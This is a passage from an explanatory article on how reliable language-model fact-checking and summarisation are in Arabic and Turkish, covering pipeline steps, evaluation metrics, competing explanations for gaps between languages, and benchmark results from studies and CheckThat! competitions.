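# Reliability of automated fact-checking and summarisation in languages other than English

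## What automated fact-checking and summarisation do, and how their errors are counted

Automated fact-checking uses software to help decide whether a factual claim is true. Automatic summarisation uses software to shorten a text while keeping its main points. Large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece, can do both. Newsrooms and fact-checking organisations use them in Arabic, Turkish and many other languages, but most of the research concerns English. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 199 papers, of which 148 used only English data and 45 covered two or more languages.

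### The steps of a fact-check

In an invented example, someone posts in Turkish on social media that the health ministry has withdrawn the measles vaccine after forty children fell ill. A fact-checking desk, with or without software, would deal with the claim in five steps.

The desk first has to notice the post among thousands of others. Claim detection software picks out statements that can be checked and are worth checking, and leaves aside opinions and jokes. The post's language already matters here, because models misread sarcasm and rhetorical questions, most of all in informal posts. Many systems then rewrite the post as one plain sentence, which researchers call claim normalisation. This step can alter the claim, and Vykopal and colleagues list among its known faults dropping details, inventing content and making the claim stronger or weaker. Turkish has a verb ending that marks an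 event as hearsay, which a careless rewrite loses.

The software next searches for an earlier fact-check, since false stories tend to return in other countries and years. An Arabic site may have debunked the same vaccine story long ago. A search for shared words would miss that article because it and the Turkish post use different alphabets, so the software has to match by meaning or translate one of the texts first. MultiClaim, a test collection for this task, contains about 206,000 fact-checks and about 31,000 pairs of a post and a matching fact-check, in dozens of languages.

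If nobody has checked the claim before, the software has to retrieve evidence. It writes a query, sends it to a search engine and selects passages from the results. What it finds depends heavily on the language of the query. The ministry's own notice will be in Turkish, while an English query tends to return reports from foreign news agencies. Vykopal and colleagues list eleven test collections for evidence retrieval. Each covers a single language, so none can measure how well software searches across languages.

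The model then compares the claim with the evidence and chooses a verdict, commonly "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence", though some schemes have six or seven grades. The claim may be in Turkish and the evidence in English. The model also draws on whatever it learned in training about Turkish health policy, which may be little or out of date.

The last step is the justification, a short text that explains the verdict to readers. It has to be in Turkish even if the evidence was in English, so the model translates and summarises at the same time. A model can also give invented reasons for a correct verdict, which Vykopal and colleagues call verification hallucination. This is awkward for an editor because the correct verdict makes the reasoning seem credible.

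Errors in one step carry over into later ones. If the first step rewrites "forty children fell ill" as "forty children died", the software searches for deaths, finds none, and refutes a claim that nobody made. A newsroom that looks only at final verdicts will not see which step caused the error.

### Summaries: faithfulness and factuality

Older programs summarised an article by copying its important sentences (extractive summarisation), while language models write new ones (abstractive summarisation). The model splits the article into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces the summary one token at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the article plus the summary so far. No step compares the finished summary with the article.

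A summary can fail by not matching its source, which is an error of faithfulness, or by being untrue, which is an error of factuality. Suppose a reporter writes that a fire injured twelve workers at a factory that opened in 2015, but the factory actually opened in 2005. A summary stating that the fire killed twelve workers is unfaithful, because the article reports that they were injured. A summary stating that the factory opened in 2015 is faithful to the article but false. A statement can also be true but unfaithful, for instance if the model adds the name of the factory's owner from memory and happens to get it right.

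*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) notes that a summary can be checked against its source alone, whereas the answer to an open question must be checked against a known correct answer. A newsroom can therefore test a summary's faithfulness with the article and a competent reader of both languages, but to test its factuality it would have to fact-check the article as well. The word "hallucination" covers both content unsupported by the source text and content unsupported by the facts. Researchers often divide it into intrinsic hallucination, where the model misrepresents the source text, and extrinsic hallucination, where it makes something up.

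Summaries written by journalists can also fail a strict test of faithfulness. *XL-Sum* (Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset of the same name, which many later studies of summarisation use. It contains about a million BBC articles in 44 languages, each paired with the short bold paragraph that the BBC prints at the top as a summary. There are 40,327 pairs in Arabic and 29,510 in Turkish, compared with 301,444 in English. Hired annotators checked samples of around 250 pairs in ten of the languages. In the Arabic sample, no summary contradicted its article, but 25% contained something that a reader could not infer from it, compared with 37% in English. More than three quarters of the summaries with additions only added details such as a first name, a job title or the full form of an acronym.

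These additions do no harm in a newspaper, but they cause problems in a test. A model trained on such summaries learns to add information of its own, some of which will be wrong. Turkish was not among the ten languages, so its rate is unknown.

### Where Arabic and Turkish stand

Researchers describe languages as high-resource or lower-resource according to how much digital text and how many labelled test sets exist for them. The distinction is a matter of degree and has little to do with the number of speakers. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) compares two official languages with 29 million and 18 million native speakers. One has 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 entries in the main catalogues of language data, while the other has 5,500 articles and 2 entries.

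Their scale, which later work uses widely, sorts languages into classes 0 to 5 by those two counts, with Wikipedia pages measuring raw text and catalogue entries measuring labelled data. Class 0 contains 2,191 languages, 88% of those counted, for which hardly anything exists in digital form. Class 5 contains seven, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Multilingual fact-checking studies such as *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) group their results by these classes. The counts are rough, however, and *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) warns that the size of a language's Wikipedia is often a poor guide to how much text the language has.

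Arabic and Turkish are in the upper half of the scale, but papers place them differently. *MLAIRE* (2026), a protocol for testing multilingual search, puts Modern Standard Arabic and Turkish in its high-resource group, which corresponds to classes 4 and 5. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) labels both as mid-resource. It is therefore worth checking which languages are included when a paper reports results for "mid-resource languages".

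Arabic and Turkish both have a much smaller share of the web than English. According to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), English accounted for 49.5% of websites in August 2026, Turkish for 1.6% and Arabic for 0.6%. Arabic has some 300 million speakers, but its share is the same as Hungarian's. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, an estimate from an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, counts pages rather than sites and gives 20.1% for English, 3.7% for Arabic and 1.1% for Turkish. The two estimates disagree on whether Arabic or Turkish has the larger share, and neither measures what any given model was trained on. Common Crawl, a foundation whose web archive many developers train on, is trying to close the gap. Its *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) describes how it prepared 18,200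 Arabic domains as starting points for future crawls.

The number of Arabic speakers is misleading partly because of dialects. The 300 million speakers share a written standard, Modern Standard Arabic, which newspapers and ministries use, but they have no single everyday language. On social media, where many of the claims worth checking first appear, people often write Egyptian, Moroccan or Levantine Arabic. These differ from the standard and from each other in vocabulary and grammar, and have no fixed spelling. *MLAIRE* lists several spoken varieties under separate codes but puts none in its high-resource group. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a collection of speech recordings, likewise puts Egyptian Arabic in class 3, one below Turkish. A system that does well on Arabic news may do noticeably worse on the posts that a fact-checker has to judge.

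Word formation causes problems in both Turkish and Arabic. Turkish strings suffixes together, so the single word *evlerimizden* means "from our houses". *Cross-Lingual Transfer and Parameter-Efficient Adaptation in the Turkic Language Family* (2026) explains that suffix chains in Turkic languages mark tense, case, possession and the source of the speaker's information, and that one word may match a whole English clause. Arabic fits vowels and prefixes around a root of consonants, so the root k-t-b gives *kitāb* (book), *kātib* (writer) and *maktab* (office). It also attaches small words to larger ones, so *wa-sa-yaktubūnahā*, "and they will write it", is written as one word. Any one form therefore appears less often than an English word would in the same amount of text, and a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) tuned on English may split these forms at points unrelated to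 their meaning.

The same grammar distorts simple scores. In XL-Sum, half of the words in the Arabic summaries do not occur in the article, against about a third in English. Some of that difference is probably grammatical, since a noun with "and" or "its" attached counts as a new word. ROUGE, the most common automatic score for summaries, counts shared words and word sequences, so an Arabic or Turkish summary can score lower because of a different word ending. In every language, ROUGE also treats synonyms as different words, and Malin and colleagues cite several studies in which scores of this type agreed poorly with human judgements of factual correctness.

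Some models can handle these words. *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026) tested whether models could build Arabic words from a root and a pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 96 to 98% right with real roots and 95 to 97% with made-up ones, which it could not have memorised. ALLaM and Fanar, two models built for Arabic, got between 1% and 81% right with real roots, depending on the prompt. Accuracy depends heavily on the model, and building a model for Arabic does not guarantee high accuracy.

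Newer models have mostly caught up on fluency in languages of this rank. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested whether five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote long texts in the requested language, across 141 languages. All five almost always did so in class 5, and their rates were similar in classes 2 to 4. In class 0, the rate ranged from 70% for Llama 4 Maverick to 89% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Writing in the right language is only a minimal test of fluency. An editor working in Turkish or Arabic should expect text that reads well whether or not its content is correct.

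### Accuracy, macro-F1, abstention and agreement

Accuracy is the share of claims to which a system gives the correct label. It is misleading when most claims have the same label. This happens in fact-checking, where most claims are false because fact-checkers mostly pick claims they already suspect. Suppose a test has 200 claims, 190 false and 10 true. A program that labels every claim "false" without reading it has an accuracy of 95%.

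Macro-F1 exposes it. For each label one computes precision (of the claims that received this label, how many deserved it) and recall (of the claims that deserved it, how many received it). F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "false", the program's precision is 190/200 = 0.95 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.974. For "true" it finds nothing, and its F1 is 0. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the labels, here about 0.49. Compare a system that actually examines the claims, and makes some mistakes:

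| | Always answers "false" | Examines each claim |
|---|---|---|
| False claims labelled correctly | 190 of 190 | 171 of 190 |
| True claims labelled correctly | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 89.5% |
| F1 for "false" | 0.974 | 0.942 |
| F1 for "true" | 0 | 0.432 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

The useless program has the highest accuracy but the lowest macro-F1. However, macro-F1 is sensitive to small changes on rare labels. If the second system recognised one more true claim, its macro-F1 would rise from 0.69 to 0.71, while its accuracy would rise by half a percentage point. Test sets in lower-resource languages are often small, so differences of that size between two systems mean little there.

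Lopsided data of this kind is normal. Gupta and Srikumar (2021), in *X-FACT*, gathered claims from 85 fact-checking sites, then removed 54 because a single label covered more than 80% of each site's claims. The resulting dataset, X-Fact, contains 31,189 claims in 25 languages other than English, each with a verdict from professional fact-checkers. Because of the removals, its mix of verdicts is more even than a working fact-checking desk would see. Its Arabic claims come from the site Misbar and its Turkish ones from Doğruluk Payı and Teyit. Researchers still use it, including in *When Scale Meets Diversity* (2025) and *SEEK* (2026).

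X-Fact has seven labels: five grades from true to false, and two for claims that fit none of them. A system that always answers "false" gets a macro-F1 of 6.9 out of 100 on the main test set. Giving the same answer every time can't score above about 14 with seven labels, because six of the seven F1 values are zero, but it can score close to 50 with two labels. A macro-F1 of 40 is therefore poor on a true-or-false test but well above guessing on X-Fact.

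The evidence in X-Fact consists of short snippets from search results. When Gupta and Srikumar examined 100 Hindi examples, the snippets were sufficient for a verdict in only 45% of cases, while the full web pages would have been enough in 83%. *Pipeline and Dataset Generation for Automated Fact-checking in Almost Any Language* (2023) points out that the snippets also do not link to documents that a program could search for, so X-Fact can be used to test verdicts but not retrieval. A claim's wording also provides clues to its verdict. An early multilingual model, mBERT, scored 38.2 on the main test set from the claim's text alone and 38.9 when it also had the snippets.

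A system may also abstain, or decline to give a verdict. Abstention differs from the verdict "not enough evidence", which is a finding about the evidence and can be right or wrong. Scores depend on how the tester counts abstentions. If a system answers 100 of 200 claims and gets 90 right, its accuracy is 90% over the claims it answered and 45% over all of them, and a reader needs both numbers. In practice, models abstain less than they should. Mukherjee and colleagues explicitly told their models that they could refuse tasks such as translation, but the models typically still answered more than 94% of the time, although far fewer of the answers were correct.

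All these scores assume that the correct label is known, and it comes from people (or, increasingly, from another language model acting as judge). The usual check is to have two people label the same items independently. Raw agreement flatters them when one label dominates, just as accuracy flatters a program. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

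kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters each call 190 of the 200 claims false and agree on 184 of them, or 92%. By chance alone they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16, and their "true" labels are close to worthless as a standard for scoring. Hasan and colleagues report kappas mostly between 0.7 and 0.9 for the checks on XL-Sum, which is high. The Qatar Computing Research Institute, which had native speakers rate the Arabic domains before it donated them to Common Crawl, flagged an annotator's work for revision if agreement with an expert fell below 90%. That threshold is for raw agreement, so one cannot tell how strict it was without knowing the mix of labels.

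## Three explanations for differences between languages

Researchers explain the gap between English and other languages in three ways. The training view is that a model has less knowledge and weaker reasoning in languages that made up little of its training text. The small-gap view is that leading models now do almost as well in other languages, and that faulty tests produce part of the remaining gap. The evidence view is that a system's verdict depends more on the evidence it finds than on the language it reasons in. Few researchers hold only one of these views, and some results support more than one.

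### The training view

A language model learns facts and grammar from the same text. If that text includes little Turkish, it contains few Turkish sentences about the country's health ministry and few examples of how Turkish expresses doubt or hearsay. The model therefore has less to recall when it finds no evidence, and is more likely to misread the evidence it does find. Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, apply this explanation to fact-checking. They write that the disparities between languages are "rooted in the pretraining data", the text from which a model first learns, and that later training in following instructions widens them.

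A model that learned a fact in English may fail to use it in another language. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) found accuracy 13% lower where languages did not share a script, partly because the models failed to match names across scripts. This affects Arabic more than Turkish, which uses Latin letters.

A wrong answer can mean that the model lacks the fact in that language or only that it is less sure of it. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) distinguishes the two with questions such as when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded (1992). A model that doesn't recognise the name outside Hindi will guess almost any year, while one that is unsure will give answers scattered around 1992. Asking several times and combining the answers reduces the scatter but can't supply a missing fact. Both problems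 may occur at once, since *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) found that answers vary significantly more from run to run in lower-resource languages.

The most controlled evidence on how well models read other languages comes from *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026), which kept the questions and expected answers in English and changed only the language of the article. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, scored about 17% lower on average across 16 languages than in English, and the drop tended to be larger in languages with fewer digital resources.

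There is similar evidence for verdicts and summaries. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* reports significant gaps between languages for models such as GPT-4o, over 61,514 claims. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people rate summaries of the same documents in English and Chinese. For three commercial models from 2024, faithfulness averaged 87.2% in English and 80.5% in Chinese. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) gives an example of a model that correctly wrote "Scottish Cup semifinal" in German, but made it the final in Hungarian and the semifinal of a "Champions Cup" in Turkish.

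If models are less reliable in some languages because they were trained on too little text in those languages, more text should reduce the problem. *AraHalluEval* (2025) found that Allam, a model trained for Arabic, avoided inventing content about as well as models built for step-by-step reasoning, and attributed this to Allam's Arabic training.

### The small-gap view

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, began with a result that seemed to support the training view. On a widely used set of 250 school mathematics problems, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Other models also did badly in French, which was odd because plenty of text exists in French.

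Much of the difference between languages came from faults in the test. Translators had introduced errors that changed the right answer. For example, the German version of "how many girls are not in the girl scout" left out the "not". The scoring program also misread numbers. Two thousand can be written as 2.000 in French, but the program read this as two. After Peter and colleagues corrected the questions and the scoring, GPT-5's gap between English and French shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2. They expect similar faults in other multilingual tests.

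The second claim of the small-gap view is that the choice of model matters more than the choice of language. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge the same facts in eight languages. Some small models did up to 28 points worse at rejecting false statements in Korean and Japanese than in Western languages, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 showed no such drop. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) examined systems that act on a model's answer only above a set level of confidence. In 8 languages, GPT-6 Luna cleared that level clearly less often than in English. The same was true of three open models in 25, 36 and 38 languages respectively. For summaries, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) found in *Preserving What Matters* that, for each of three models, average faithfulness scores for English and nine other languages differed by at most 0.07 points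 out of 10.

The mathematics result is limited evidence about fact-checking, because solving a school problem requires no local knowledge, such as knowledge of Turkish politics. Smaller models also still had real gaps between languages after the test was repaired. OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B, for example, scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili. The leading models now score close to 100% in every language on the repaired test, which leaves almost no room for it to show a difference between languages. *XLGoBench* (2026), which used tasks of adjustable difficulty, found nearly perfect scores in all its languages on easy tasks and gaps only at intermediate difficulty. *Knowledge Localization* argues that inconsistency between languages "shifted to new tasks" as models improved, and that it is more common for rarer information. Many of the claims that a local newsroom checks involve such information.

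### The evidence view

Even a model that reads perfectly can give a wrong verdict if its source is wrong, irrelevant or missing. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, fact-checkers' articles with the verdicts removed. The model correctly rejected 80% of the English claims. This fell to 17% when she altered details in the most relevant sentences, with everything still in English. Better evidence can also help across languages. *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu* (2025) reports its best verdicts in both languages from an approach that retrieves documents before judging.

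Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, an audit made with the Persian-language fact-checking project Factnameh, compared answers to political questions about Iran in August 2026. It concludes that "the search layer, not the model" explains much of what had earlier seemed to be differences of character between models. When seven models used the same search index, their average scores for how far they challenged the Iranian state's account almost converged. Those scores measure slant, not accuracy, and they show similarity between models, not between languages. The audit's more direct evidence about language is that Gemini searched the web for 21% of the Persian prompts, compared with 54% of the same prompts in English.

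Public broadcasters have argued that errors are serious everywhere. The European Broadcasting Union's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) covers ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 18 countries and 14 languages. Journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, with serious sourcing faults in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. Jean Philip De Tender of the EBU called the failings "systemic, cross-border, and multilingual". However, none of the countries was Arabic- or Turkish-speaking, and rates for individual languages could differ from the overall 45%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, mainly because of its sourcing.

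### Why one accuracy figure cannot decide between them

The EBU and BBC ask developers to publish their results by language and market. That would help, but one accuracy figure per language still can't show why a system does worse in one of them. Accuracy depends on how often the system finds evidence and on how often it is right with and without it:

accuracy = (share with evidence × accuracy with evidence) + (share without evidence × accuracy without evidence)

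Suppose a system reads English and Turkish equally well, and in both languages it is right 90% of the time when it finds evidence and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If it finds evidence for 80% of English claims, its accuracy in English is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. If it finds evidence for only 50% of Turkish claims, its accuracy in Turkish is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%.

The same 70% can arise in other ways. The system may find evidence as often in Turkish as in English, but give the right verdict only 75% of the time when it finds evidence in Turkish. Or it may do equally well in both languages, but a scoring fault marks 15% of its Turkish verdicts wrong whether or not they are correct.

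| Invented case | Finds evidence | Right with evidence | Right without | Verdicts lost to scoring | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 90% | 50% | 0% | 82% |
| Turkish, weaker search | 50% | 90% | 50% | 0% | 70% |
| Turkish, weaker reading | 80% | 75% | 50% | 0% | 70% |
| Turkish, faulty scoring | 80% | 90% | 50% | 15% | 70% |

Each explanation needs a different remedy, such as better Turkish queries for weaker search, another model for weaker reading, or a corrected test for faulty scoring. One way to tell them apart is to give the system good evidence for every claim, so that search no longer matters. If the cause is weaker search, Turkish accuracy then rises to 90%, the same as English. If it is weaker reading, accuracy stops at 75%, and if it is faulty scoring, at about 77%. The last two figures are too close to distinguish in a small test, so someone who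 reads Turkish also has to check the verdicts marked wrong.

### Which views can be true together

The small-gap and evidence views are compatible. A leading model may read Turkish as well as it reads English but find fewer sources in Turkish, as in the weaker-search case above. The training and evidence views are also compatible, and the problems they describe compound each other. A model that learned little about Turkey in training loses most when search fails, because it then has only that training to rely on.

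When search and reading are both weak, nobody can say exactly how much of the gap each one causes. If the system finds Turkish evidence for 50% of claims, and is right 75% of the time with evidence and 50% of the time without it, its accuracy is 62.5%. Fixing either fault alone raises accuracy to 70%, a gain of 7.5 points. Fixing the other then raises it to 82%, a gain of 12 points. The second fix adds more, whichever it is, so a study that improves only search or only the model may understate how much that improvement would add once the other fault is fixed.

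The training view can be true of some models and the small-gap view of others. Small models may do badly in Swahili for lack of training text, while leading models do well in Turkish. Even large differences between models don't refute the training view, because models learn from different mixtures of languages. In the study by Park and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 avoided the drop in Korean and Japanese that Llama 3.1 showed at the same size, so size alone can't explain the difference.

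The two views do conflict over leading models in languages with a fair amount of text, such as Arabic and Turkish. The results of da Silva and Eicher are compatible with both. On a scale from 0 to 1, their models scored 0.061 lower in Portuguese than in English, but the average for the other 16 languages was only 0.016 below Portuguese. Portuguese is in the same resource class as Turkish. Most of the loss therefore came from switching from English to another language, which a shortage of text does not readily explain. The scoring may explain some of the loss. It counted words shared with reference answers in English, many of which another language model had written from the English articles. A model reading the English version could reuse the expected words, while one reading Portuguese had to translate and might choose synonyms.

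### The points in dispute

The disagreement comes down to four points that experiments can test.

1. Do verdicts get worse when only the language changes? To find out, one gives a model the same claims and the same evidence in two languages. If leading models make more errors in Turkish, and more still in languages with less text, that favours the training view. If only small or older models do, it favours the small-gap view. If verdicts are equal under these conditions but diverge once the system has to search for itself, the evidence view gains. Shah's results may look decisive here, since Llama 3.1 8B correctly rejected 80% of claims in English and 18% in Romanian with good evidence for both. But each language had its own claims, and the Romanian ones may have been harder.

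2. Does retrieval explain the fall? A tester can swap the evidence, giving the system the documents it found for the English version of a claim when it judges the Turkish version, and the reverse. If accuracy follows the documents, the evidence view is right about that system. If it follows the language of the claim, the training view is. The tester also has to record whether the system searched at all, and whether any useful document existed. A better search engine can't find a ministry notice that nobody published.

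3. Are summaries less faithful? When an editor supplies the article there is nothing to search for, so the evidence view gives no reason to expect a difference, and the contest is between the other two. More unsupported statements in Turkish summaries than in English summaries of the same articles would favour the training view. Differences smaller than those between models would favour the small-gap view. At present the human ratings collected by Min and colleagues deserve more weight than the scores of Fahimi and colleagues, whose LLM judge gave almost every summary close to full marks. The human ratings, however, concern models about two years old.

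4. Are the measurements valid? The test is to correct the translations and the scoring, then run the same models again. A gap that disappears favours the small-gap view, and one that survives favours the training view. Faults can also hide a gap. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that models' failures on such tests were logical and factual, not linguistic, so a good score may reveal little about command of the language. Familiar material can hide a gap too. Da Silva and Eicher measured a loss of 0.076 on articles that the models might have seen in training and 0.086 on newer ones, a difference barely larger than chance would produce. If it is real, the higher figure is the relevant one for a newsroom, where most claims concern recent events.

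## Claim verification in Arabic and Turkish

Most tests of automated verdicts in Arabic and Turkish use claims that local fact-checking sites have already judged. The labels therefore come from professionals, but nearly every claim is false, and the claims may have been in the models' training data. Both problems affect most of the scores in this section.

### Arabic claims judged from memory

*Can LLMs Verify Arabic Claims?* (Gupta, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tested four models released in 2023 and 2024 on 771 Arabic claims from X-Fact. The models received no evidence and could not search, so the test measured what they had retained from training. They had to answer "true" or "false", and any other answer counted as wrong.

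The study compared four ways of prompting a model to label a claim. The simplest is a direct question, which gives the claim and an instruction to label it. Another adds an instruction to reason step by step in English, on the theory that a model understands an Arabic claim better that way. With repeated sampling, the model writes three separate lines of reasoning in English, and the most common verdict is used. Cross-lingual prompting uses two prompts. The first has the model explain in English what the Arabic task involves, and the second has it reason its way to a verdict.

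| Accuracy | Direct question | Reasoning in English | Three samples and a vote | Cross-lingual prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.0% | 66.9% | 68.6% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 40.2% | 61.2% | 59.7% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 30.6% | 49.7% | 52.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.9% | 59.8% | 63.7% | 78.2% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that cross-lingual prompting is the best method and brings notable gains. However, 730 of the 771 claims are false, so a program that always answered "false" would score 94.7%, higher than every figure in the table.

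The best result, 664 correct answers out of 771 from Llama 3 8B, could include all 41 true claims or none. Its macro-F1 could therefore be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.68, while always answering "false" would score 0.49. The study reports only accuracy, which does not show whether the model could distinguish true claims from false ones. The published counts are also a little unreliable, since some rows add up to fewer than 771 claims.

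In the table, Gemini 1.0 Pro gave the wrong verdict on 531 claims when asked directly. At most 41 of those claims were true, so it accepted at least 490 of the 730 false claims, or about two thirds.

The same group had already tested these methods on a more even mix of true and false claims in Turkish. In *Multilingual Fact-Checking using LLMs*, Singhal, Law and colleagues (2024) took 250 true and 250 false Turkish claims from X-Fact, so always answering "false" would score 50%. To fill both halves, they counted "mostly true" as true, and "mostly false" and "partly true/misleading" as false.

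| Accuracy on Turkish claims | Direct question | Cross-lingual prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.8% | 51.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53.8% | 54.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 51.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.2% | 64.4% |

Cross-lingual prompting raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B by more than 27 points in Arabic and lowered it by one point in Turkish. The most likely reason is that the method made models answer "false" more often, which raises accuracy only when nearly all the claims are false. This explanation is an inference, because the two tests differed in both language and claims. In Turkish, only GPT-4o improved much, largely because it gave fewer unclear answers (28 instead of 60). Of the claims it answered clearly, it got 66% right with a direct question and 68% with cross-lingual prompting.

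### Arabic claims judged with evidence

Systems that retrieve Arabic evidence before giving a verdict are only a few years old. In *Ta'keed*, Althabiti, Alsalka and Atwell (2024) described what they call the first generative fact-checking system for Arabic. The system searches for snippets, gives a verdict and writes an explanation. Its verdicts reached an F1 of 0.72 on a small test set that the researchers compiled themselves.

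Results on X-Fact's own seven labels are much worse. In *Cross-Lingual Fact Verification*, Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues (2025) gave three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters the claims together with X-Fact's evidence. Arabic stayed below 0.13 macro-F1 with every model, whether prompted or fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples). A program that gives every claim the same label could score about as well. Part of the failure came from the language of the replies rather than the judgement of claims, and a newsroom could fix that part with a few lines of code. The instructions asked for a label in English, but the fine-tuned Mistral Nemo replied in Arabic 174 times, although its maker lists Arabic as a supported language.

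The highest Arabic score comes from CheckThat!, an annual competition in automated fact-checking. One of its 2025 tasks covered claims containing numbers or dates, in Arabic, English and Spanish. *LIS at CheckThat! 2025* (Le, Badache and colleagues, 2025) describes the single design that won in all three languages. In it, a model turns the claim into questions, a search program finds the closest text for each question, and a fine-tuned Mistral model with 24 billion parameters gives the verdict.

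| CheckThat! 2025, numerical claims | Arabic | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible verdicts | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Training claims | 2,191 | 9,935 | 1,506 |
| Evidence texts to search | 5,022 | 426,741 | 10,101 |
| Share of false claims in the test | 57% | 62% | 85% |
| Macro-F1 of the winning system | 0.960 | 0.595 | 0.503 |

The system scored far higher in Arabic than in English, but the Arabic test was easier, so the scores do not show that the system is more reliable in Arabic. The Arabic test left out the verdict "conflicting", which is the hardest for systems to predict, because the organisers had too few such claims in Arabic. The system also had fewer than two evidence texts to search per claim, compared with about 26 in English.

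In their *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025), the organisers call the winning Arabic score surprisingly high and point to the lack of a third verdict in the Arabic task. That can't be the whole explanation, because the runner-up also chose between two verdicts and scored 0.635. Abdallah, Fekry and El-Beltagy (2025) describe the runner-up in *NGU_Research at CheckThat2025*. It prompted GPT-4.1-mini for verdicts without fine-tuning it. V and colleagues credit the winner's fine-tuning and better search.

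Fine-tuning may have taught the model to recognise how true and false claims are written rather than to check them against evidence. The organisers gathered the Arabic claims from news outlets, social media and fact-checking sites, and 45% of those in the training set are true, compared with 8% in Spanish. If many of the true claims came from news reports and the false ones from fact-checkers, a model could score well by telling news prose from rumour. Training and testing the model on the claims alone would show how much of the 0.960 score depends on evidence.

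The 2026 competition reused the 3,260 Arabic claims, and the organisers promised new test sets to avoid leakage. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) explain in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* that GPT-4o-mini had written 20 separate chains of reasoning for each training claim, each ending in a verdict. Competitors had to train a model to pick out the sound ones. Sinha and Shrestha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, reached a macro-F1 of 84.9 out of 100 in Arabic and 59.0 in English, which again had three possible verdicts. By their description, the selection model was given only the claim and the proposed verdict, without the evidence or the reasoning, so it too may have learned mainly how true and false claims are worded.

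### Arabic-built models and dialect

Sinha and Shrestha got their Arabic result with AraBERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model trained on Arabic text. It scored 2.5 points higher than a general model, which scored 82.3. This gives some support to the view that training on Arabic text helps, but the lead is small compared with the 32-point gap between the two best teams of 2025, neither of which used a model built for Arabic.

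Most other Arabic work from 2026 concerns factual knowledge, which is related to verification but a different skill. *AraDynFact* (Iacobacci, Altam and colleagues, 2026) uses Arabic Wikipedia to test Arabic-built and general models on facts about the Arab world. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on answers to Arabic questions, separates spotting a false statement from identifying the correct fact, because a system may do the first without the second. A fact-checker needs to do both, since readers want to know what is true as well as what is false.

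*Jais 3* (2026) describes how the developers of a recent Arabic model used other models to check its training data. They generated about 1.4 million questions and answers about Arab countries, roughly 70% of them in the dialect of the country concerned. Two other models checked every answer from memory, and the developers rejected those that both flagged. They found that this missed recent changes and any fact that all the models had wrong, so for the most error-prone topics they checked some 220,000 examples against a fixed copy of Arabic Wikipedia. A newsroom that asks a second model to confirm the first model's verdict, with no source to consult, risks missing the same kinds of error.

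None of these studies gives a separate score for verdicts on claims in dialect, so it is still unknown how well any model judges a post in Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic. Gupta and colleagues leave dialects to future work, and the training data behind *Jais 3* shows only that its makers thought dialect important.

### Turkish: FCTR and training on English claims

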